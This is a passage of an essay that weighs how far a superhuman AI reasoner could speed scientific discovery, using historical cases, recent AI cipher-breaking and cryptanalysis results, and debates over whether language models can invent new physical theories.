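General relativity would be even harder to infer. At the Earth's surface, its corrections to Newton's theory are about one part in a billion, so the two theories' predictions for a one-metre fall differ by roughly a billionth of a metre, which is too little for any webcam to detect. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore almost exactly 1, and the reasoner's odds would barely change.

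A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that the starting odds might not favour Newton. His law looks simpler to people, but a mind fluent in the geometry of curved spaces might find Einstein's equations about as simple. This reply doesn't address constant downward acceleration, which is simpler than either. Another reply is that a picture shows much more than a fall. Apples and grass depend on chemistry, which depends on deeper laws that might point towards relativity. Titotal's post anticipates this objection, since both of its pictures, one of an apple and one of grass, were made by computer graphics programs that contained no relativity.

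Yudkowsky could also reply that he claimed only that the reasoner would consider general relativity, but a long enough list will include any theory. If general relativity is one of a million equally plausible candidates, the reasoner still needs 20 more bits of evidence to reach even odds. Titotal's argument is stronger here. The dispute matters less for the historical delays, where a reasoner would have had many experimental results to read. Titotal agrees that an AI with all the results people had could have worked out the laws of physics far faster than they did.

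### What intelligence can't speed up

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala considers how far expertise could exceed the human level. He accepts that prediction has limits, because small errors grow over time in systems such as the weather, and forecasting further ahead can require exponentially more measurements. But he sees no reason to think people are close to those limits. When people simulate a process in their heads, they usually manage only about three causes and six steps. In a forecasting tournament, the best forecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the rest predicted events 100 days away.

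Sotala also stresses that experts need feedback. Weather forecasters and livestock judges become good at their work because they soon learn whether they were right, while clinical psychologists and stockbrokers tend not to become good at theirs, however long they practise. Doctors who treated ulcers also got poor feedback, since many ulcers healed without effective treatment and most came back after the usual treatment. Even a brilliant doctor in the 1950s would have learned little about the cause from watching patients, and would have needed a controlled trial.

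In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists five limits on what intelligence can do. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have too few measurements to choose between their many theories. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and institutions slow things down, and the laws of physics can't be broken. But Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time, for example by designing new instruments or replacing slow animal experiments with quicker ones.

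He also thinks the most important discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as fast with more talented researchers, because people could have made many of them years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists now use to edit genes. He writes that they had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could be used this way. But much of that delay came from missing data. In 1987 biologists had recorded only some puzzling repeated sequences of DNA, and they did not show until 2007 that bacteria use them against viruses. Developing a gene-editing tool from there took about five years and also required experiments.

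### How many years would it save?

Suppose scientists took 50 years to accept a conclusion. For the first 25 years the decisive data did not exist, for the next 10 nobody drew the right inference, and for the last 15 the people who had drawn it were trying to persuade the rest. A reasoner that drew every inference instantly, but only read what others published, would save 10 years, and greater intelligence would not increase that saving.

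The reasoner can save more time if it also chooses the experiments. Suppose scientists waited 10 of the first 25 years for an instrument that nobody could have built sooner, and the other 15 passed because nobody ran the right experiment. If the reasoner asks for that experiment at once and it takes three years, the first part shrinks from 25 years to 13. Suppose also that a better argument cuts persuasion from 15 years to the 5 that people still need to read and repeat the work.

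| Years spent on | Actual history | Instant inference | And better experiments | And better argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 25 | 25 | 13 | 13 |
| Inference | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuasion | 15 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 40 | 28 | 18 |
| Saved | – | 10 | 22 | 32 |

With instant inference alone, the reasoner would reach the conclusion after 25 years, and the profession would accept it 15 years later. In practice the three parts overlap, because people often collect the decisive data only after somebody has thought of the hypothesis.

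The choice of experiments can greatly affect how long it takes to find the right explanation. Suppose there are 1,000 equally plausible explanations and each experiment takes a year. Testing the explanations one at a time takes about 500 years on average. A reasoner who designs each experiment so that half of the remaining explanations predict one result and half predict the other needs only ten experiments, which take one year in total if it can plan them all in advance and run them at the same time. Real experiments are rarely this reliable or evenly split. One that gives the right answer only 80% of the time supplies 0.28 bits of information, compared with 1 bit from a perfectly reliable one, so the reasoner would need at least 36 of them, though they could also run at the same time.

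Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways a reasoner could wait less by thinking more. It might realise that earlier observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many quick but less reliable tests in parallel. It might also build something that works whichever theory is true. They cite the Human Genome Project, which was expected to take 15 years but finished two years early, after researchers used better methods and equipment to map most of the genome in the last two years. They concede that thinking a thousand times faster would not produce technology a thousand times faster, because the slowest remaining step would limit the speed.

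Shortening the last part, persuasion, depends on other people. In the famous cases, much of the delay in persuading them arose because the people who were right argued badly. Semmelweis tied a good practice, handwashing, to an overstated theory, and Wegener defended continental drift with forces that were too weak and a false speed for Greenland. A better reasoner would have left out such claims and answered the main objection first. It could also have offered demonstrations that opponents could check for themselves, as the Navy did for lemon juice with its voyage to Madras. But readers who can't follow the reasoning have no quick way to tell a superhuman reasoner from someone who is confident and wrong. Better arguments also may not persuade a professor who is protecting his position, or secure funding for a trial that no company wants.

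### Drift, ulcers and handwashing

In 1912 a superhuman reasoner could have combined Wegener's matching coasts with Fisher's currents beneath the crust and taken drift seriously, but it could not have been confident. By 1931, with du Toit's comparisons and Holmes's mechanism, it might reasonably have thought drift more likely than not, about 37 years before the profession did. To settle the question, it could have asked for magnetic measurements of lavas of the same age from several continents. Bernard Brunhes had measured reversed magnetism in French lava in 1906, so a survey might have given a fairly clear answer by the early 1940s.

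For ulcers, inference alone would have saved little time, because even a perfect reader of the medical journals would probably have been undecided until 1988, six years before the American panel met. Better experiments could have saved nearly thirty years. By 1960 a reasoner who connected the urease in the stomach with Freedberg and Barron's bacteria could have asked for new samples stained with silver, and for a trial of several pairs of antibiotics at once. Doctors would still have had to follow the patients for a year or more to see whose ulcers returned, and some of the pairs would have failed. If one pair had worked, the answer could have come in the mid-1960s.

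A reasoner who read Holmes's essay in 1843 and knew the death rates in Vienna's two clinics could have suspected the doctors' hands. It could have asked staff in half of the first clinic's wards to wash in chlorine. If washing lowered the first clinic's death rate to the second's, there would have been about 39 deaths in 1,000 births with washing and 99 in 1,000 without. That difference is more than five standard errors, and the clinic handled 2,000 births in about seven months. Because the infection came in clusters, a careful reasoner would have wanted a longer trial, but two years should have been enough. It could have known by 1845 that washing saved lives, about four years before Semmelweis had comparable evidence and some twenty before Späth changed his mind. It might also have suspected that a living agent was responsible, but it could not yet have proved it.

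## What has AI found in evidence that people already had?

We can't test what a superhuman reasoner would have concluded from the evidence available in 1912, but AI systems now solve problems that people had enough information to solve years ago. Old ciphers are the clearest case, because Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1949 how to calculate whether a coded message contains enough evidence to be deciphered.

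### Reading old ciphers

In a simple substitution cipher, every letter of the alphabet stands for another letter. There are about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> ways to pair them, so singling out the right key takes about 88 bits of evidence. A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits of information, but English is so predictable that it carries only about 1.5. The other 3.2 bits are redundancy. They let a codebreaker reject wrong keys, which nearly always turn the message into gibberish. Shannon's unicity distance is the length at which only one key should survive:

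unicity distance = bits in the key / redundancy per letter = 88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

With 20 letters, about 20 million keys would still give plausible English. With 40, the chance that even one wrong key would do so is about one in a trillion. More complicated ciphers have longer keys and need more text. But a long enough message contains sufficient evidence from the day somebody writes it, so any delay in deciphering it comes from the difficulty of the search or from nobody trying.

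In 2026 Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer, used an AI model to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that the model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took six hours. The letter gave the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. Church had to learn "very little" about codebreaking. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), he gave the model one blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal. The model transcribed the marks and broke the code, which are normally jobs for different specialists.

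The letter went unread for 217 years, but the delay seems to have come mostly from a lack of interest, so it is a poor measure of how hard the cipher was. Readers of the journal had the text for only 57 of those years, and breaking the code by hand might have taken a few weeks. Church said that ciphers like this one are often neglected because historians have more important problems to solve.

Many other solutions followed the same pattern. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September. *Un dispaccio nazista rimasto segreto per 85 anni decifrato in 10 ore* (Sciortino, 2026) describes how a Bloomberg employee with no codebreaking experience read a 1941 German Enigma message in ten hours, also using GPT-6 Astra.

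Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data. The shortest may have no unique solution. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, but a reader soon posted a link to a claimed refutation. The cipher consists of two lines of numbers. If a message that short has a long key, several solutions can read equally well, and even a very capable solver couldn't tell which is correct.

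AI also makes more evidence available by reading documents that people could not open or had no time to transcribe. In June 2026, researchers in Italy announced the first complete virtual unrolling of a scroll carbonised by Vesuvius in AD 79. The scroll is a treatise on ethics. At Notre-Dame in Paris, an AI system has transcribed 14,600 pages of medieval Latin records, with 88 to 94% of the characters correct. Julie Claustre, the historian who leads the project, said transcribing them by hand would take several decades. Any evidence in these records has existed for centuries, but nobody could search it.

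### One missing step

Hardly anybody had been trying to read the letter of 1809, but experts had spent years trying to break HAWK, a method of signing digital documents. Its designers published it in 2022 and hoped it would withstand quantum computers. HAWK disguises a very regular lattice, which is a grid of points in a space of many dimensions. To forge a signature, an attacker would have to work out how the disguised grid matches the original. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard when Anthropic announced an attack on it on 28 July 2026.

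Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher who was not an expert on lattices set several copies of the model Claude Mythos Preview to work on the problem with access to published research. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry in the lattice could attack HAWK, but left open whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that could be found efficiently. One copy tried the key idea and rejected it as infeasible, but a second copy pursued it and made it work. Ideas survive in a similar way in Zollman's model of divided research groups, where some members keep working on an idea after others have given up on it.

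The attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 to find, develop and check. It cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK would now need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended. Longer keys would reduce its efficiency, which was its main attraction.

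The model's attack on HAWK combined ideas that specialists already had. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), writes that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of well-known tools. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Daan van Gent, who had been working towards an attack, says that one modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, adds that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that a person reached similar results later the same week.

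If that person worked independently, the model may have brought the result forward by only a few days. But anyone who had heard that an attack existed already had a hint, so the model could have saved more time, though it is unlikely to have saved more than the three and a half years since HAWK's publication. Ducas thinks the harder part is finding the right direction, and people had done much of that.

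AI also helped to reject a false claim about HAWK. In June 2026 four researchers published an attack that they thought could recover a key in polynomial time, meaning the work grows only as a fixed power of the key's size. The argument depended on several unproved assumptions. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes testing it with two AI models, using perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours. If the claim were right, doubling the size should have multiplied one part of the work by about eight. In his experiments, a closely related quantity rose about 360-fold. He traced the problem to one of the assumptions and published his analysis ten days after the original paper. Rejecting false ideas this quickly leaves time to consider more of them.

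The training that gives a model this knowledge can also pass on experts' pessimism. Anthropic also asked Claude to improve the best attacks on simplified versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The first runs stopped with messages that AES was too well studied to have anything easy left to find. A researcher then told the model that models tended to give up because they thought the task impossible. Several days and a few more prompts later, it had found an attack on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. The attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far too slow to use. The model almost missed it because it had treated other people's failure as stronger evidence than it was, much as ulcer researchers had after Rosenow's mistakes.

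### Faster acceptance

HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July, one day after the public announcement. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they had first confirmed the attack. They had known of it since June, but a delay of a month or so is very short compared with the cases from medicine and geology. Readers did not need to trust Anthropic, because anybody could run its program against a weakened version of HAWK and see it recover the secret key within hours.

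The AES attack was much harder to check because it would take too long to run. The model took about a week to find and refine it, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Green writes that models are better at producing results that look real but are misleading than at producing real ones. If a model proposes ten results in a week and each takes two people a month to check, most of the delay shifts from finding results to getting them accepted.

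A computer can do much of the checking of a mathematical proof. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author or an AI model writes every step in a form that a program can test. A small, carefully written core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or earlier results. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to follow the argument or know anything about its author. Reputation, age and specialism, which slowed several of the discoveries in earlier sections, should then matter much less.

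People still have to check that the theorem in the computer means what they think it means, because a correct proof can establish something slightly different from the claim in the title. Green notes that this check often requires an expert, though it usually takes far less time than checking the whole proof. Saarinen mentions recent conference papers with 50 pages of proofs that reviewers were not required to read, so a computer check would often improve on present practice.

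Some mathematical results are even easier to check. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when someone can run a set of polynomial formulas backwards to recover the original numbers. One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and Green says this one is simple and people can compute with it. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev et al., 2026) explains that the construction was opaque at first and that its geometric meaning became clear only later. Mathematicians could therefore know that the conjecture was false before they understood why.

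Calculation can't settle a claim about ulcers or continents. A computer could confirm that the bacterial theory of ulcers predicts fewer relapses after antibiotics, but doctors would still have to treat patients and see whether fewer relapsed.

### Sending a model back in time

Researchers can test whether AI could make discoveries in empirical science from old evidence by hiding a known discovery from a model and checking whether the model makes it. Demis Hassabis, who leads the AI company Google DeepMind, proposed a test with a cutoff of 1911. As Shalyt and colleagues describe it, developers would remove general relativity from the training data, provide only earlier observations and consistency requirements, and see whether the system arrives at principles like Einstein's.

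A 2026 proposal called the Einstein Test sets out a fuller procedure:

1. A committee chooses a past breakthrough and collects the knowledge that existed before it.
2. The system learns only from that collection.
3. The testers describe the problems that puzzled scientists at the time, without pointing out the clues that later proved important.
4. The system may ask for experiments. A team supplies the results if scientists of the period could have carried them out.
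5. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

Because of the fourth step, this tests the choice of experiments as well as inference. For example, a system that requested magnetic measurements of old lavas in 1931 would get credit for choosing the right experiment.

Michael Hla attempted a test of this kind in *Machina Mirabilis* with a historical language model, which learns only from text written before a chosen year, in this case 1900. Shalyt and colleagues cite the attempt but still do not consider any AI system to have discovered a new physical principle.

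A failure of this kind is hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1900 than developers use to train a modern model, and a small model trained on so little text may be unable to follow an argument in physics, let alone invent one. Researchers should therefore train a model of the same size on modern data for comparison. If that model also fails at comparable problems, the historical model's failure is little evidence about whether a larger historical model could succeed.

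Success can mislead too, because later knowledge easily gets into the texts and prompts. A library may list a scanned book under the date of its first edition when the scan is of a later edition with new footnotes. If this affects only one page in 100,000, a collection of 10 million pages contains 100 pages with later text. The person who writes the prompts also knows the answer. Asking a model whether falling freely would feel like floating already gives it much of Einstein's insight.

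Changing the names in a problem gives some idea of how much a model depends on what it has read. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test of a small open OpenAI model on five scientific disputes, three historical and two invented. For each, the model had to identify which of two accounts reinterpreted the existing theory, as Einstein's relativity reinterpreted equations that Hendrik Lorentz had explained with an invisible ether. A random guess would be right half the time.

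| Dispute | Real names | Names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two invented disputes | 83% | 25% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% |

The model did no better than chance overall when the names were disguised. Relativity was the exception, probably because its best-known formula is recognisable whatever letters it uses. Hassabis chose relativity for his test, so relying on renaming to hide it would be risky.

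But memory of the history can't explain the whole difference. The model also did much better when given the names in the two invented disputes, which it could not have read about. Ordinary words carry information about how things work, and disguising them removes this as well as the historical clues. Each dispute also had only 12 trials, and larger models might do better.

Testing a model on discoveries made after its training ended avoids the risk that it has already seen the answers. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) does this in materials science and genomics by checking whether models can produce the exact results that scientists later published. It finds that success depends heavily on how many facts appear just once in the training data. A model that has learned from many such facts seems better able to fill in missing ones. This kind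 of test shows whether a model can extend a known pattern, which is easier than finding a new theory.

### Whether language models can jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks present language models would fail Hassabis's test for a deeper reason than size or data. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from given rules. Induction finds a general rule in many examples. Abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. He accepts that models are good at deduction and induction, and that one might derive general relativity if someone supplied Einstein's starting assumptions, but he claims it could not have invented them.

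Zahavy gives two reasons. First, Newton's theory fitted the observations so well that a system trained to reduce its errors would have had almost nothing to correct. It would probably have explained the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit with a hidden planet, as astronomers did. Second, Einstein found his main idea by imagining a physical experience. A person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and a person in an accelerating lift in space would feel as if gravity were pulling them down. Zahavy argues that models process descriptions of such experiences without having the experiences themselves, and that they need simulated worlds in which they can act.

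The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy concedes models can perform ordinary abduction, choosing the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. The objection applies only when nobody has yet put the explanation into words.

Zahavy's first reason is weaker than it looks. The gap between Mercury's orbit and Newton's prediction was small but nine times its uncertainty, and Einstein hoped from early on to explain it. Zahavy himself says that a model could detect that Newton's absolute time conflicts with a constant speed of light. That conflict would have been a reason to look for a new theory even if Mercury's orbit had matched Newton's prediction.

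The second reason doesn't show that a body is necessary. By Einstein's time, experiments had shown that the mass that resists a push and the mass that gravity pulls on are equal to within one part in a billion. Newton's theory didn't explain why. Einstein may have seen the answer by imagining a fall, but someone who had never felt one could have read the published measurements and asked whether the two masses were really the same thing.

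Farmer (2026) makes a related reply in *Abduction Without a Body?*, arguing that some discoveries consist in recognising that two structures from different fields are the same, and that a good diagram can make this visible without physical experience. He describes a model that was given a figure from research on gravitational waves, proposed that the mathematics behind it was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from the distortion of distant galaxies, and then verified this. Farmer says that a single episode can refute a claim that something is impossible, but can't show how often models succeed. Even the refutation depends on accepting that this was abduction of the kind Zahavy means.

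Another reply is that physicists could have reached general relativity by a different route. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports Yong Zheng-Xin's argument that Richard Feynman later derived the same equations from special relativity and quantum field theory, mostly by deduction. This shows that nobody needs to imagine a falling man to reach the theory, but it would not help a model with a training cutoff of 1911, because quantum field theory did not yet exist.

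Balani and Panda agree with Zahavy's conclusion but blame the lack of any extra penalty for current models when they are wrong. They cite tests in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% on harder problems while the spread of its predictions hardly changed. By contrast, they argue, Max Planck proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light in separate units, without any bodily experience to guide him, because the old theory made the intolerable prediction that a hot object would give off infinite energy.

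Their account of the history is doubtful, because Planck was responding mainly to new measurements that an older formula did not fit, and physicists made the infinite energy famous only later. The tests do show that a model can be badly wrong without any sign of it in its predictions. But a model that can run experiments doesn't have to rely on its own confidence. In the work on HAWK, a failed calculation could show that an idea was wrong even if the model had been confident in it.

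Shalyt and colleagues divide discoveries in physics into three kinds: new solutions or predictions, such as the shape of a protein; new equations or laws, such as Kepler's; and new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as calculus or general relativity. AI systems have made discoveries of the first two kinds but none of the third. The best-known recent systems have moved away from explanation. They predict weather or protein shapes accurately without producing a formula that anyone can read.

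In their view, the missing skill is judging which strange idea is worth years of work. Scientists rarely write down how they judge this, so models have little to learn from. Training also rewards answers that look reasonable to most experts, whereas Einstein held on to an unusual idea for about a decade. Anthropic's trouble getting Claude to work on AES fits this account, although a few prompts solved the problem.

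AI's failure to produce a new framework so far is weaker evidence of its limits than it might seem, because people hardly ever produce one either. Suppose physicists do so once every 20 years on average. An AI system that had matched the whole profession for the past two years would still have a 90% chance of having produced none. Shalyt and colleagues also consider the possibility that physics has no more simple, testable theories left to find. They suggest testing this by giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws. If the systems can discover those laws but still produce nothing new in real physics, the reason may be a lack of theories left to find rather than a limitation of AI.

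### From published papers to the laboratory

AI systems have had more success with the kind of discovery Don Swanson made when he linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome. Google's AI co-scientist is a group of language-model agents that read published research, propose hypotheses and criticise one another's proposals. In one test, biologists gave it introductory information about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and it proposed a mechanism that matched their unpublished laboratory findings. This is close to a fair historical test because the system could not have read the answer. However, it could read the field's earlier papers, and the biologists had already chosen a question with an interesting answer.

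The same system suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of them inhibited the cancer's cells in laboratory tests. The significance of this result depends on how many drugs the researchers tried and how often drugs picked without AI would have done the same. If a drug chosen at random had a 5% chance of passing, at least one of 30 such drugs would pass 79% of the time. Many treatments that work on cells fail in patients. Fish oil also looked promising in its first trial, but later studies did not confirm the result.
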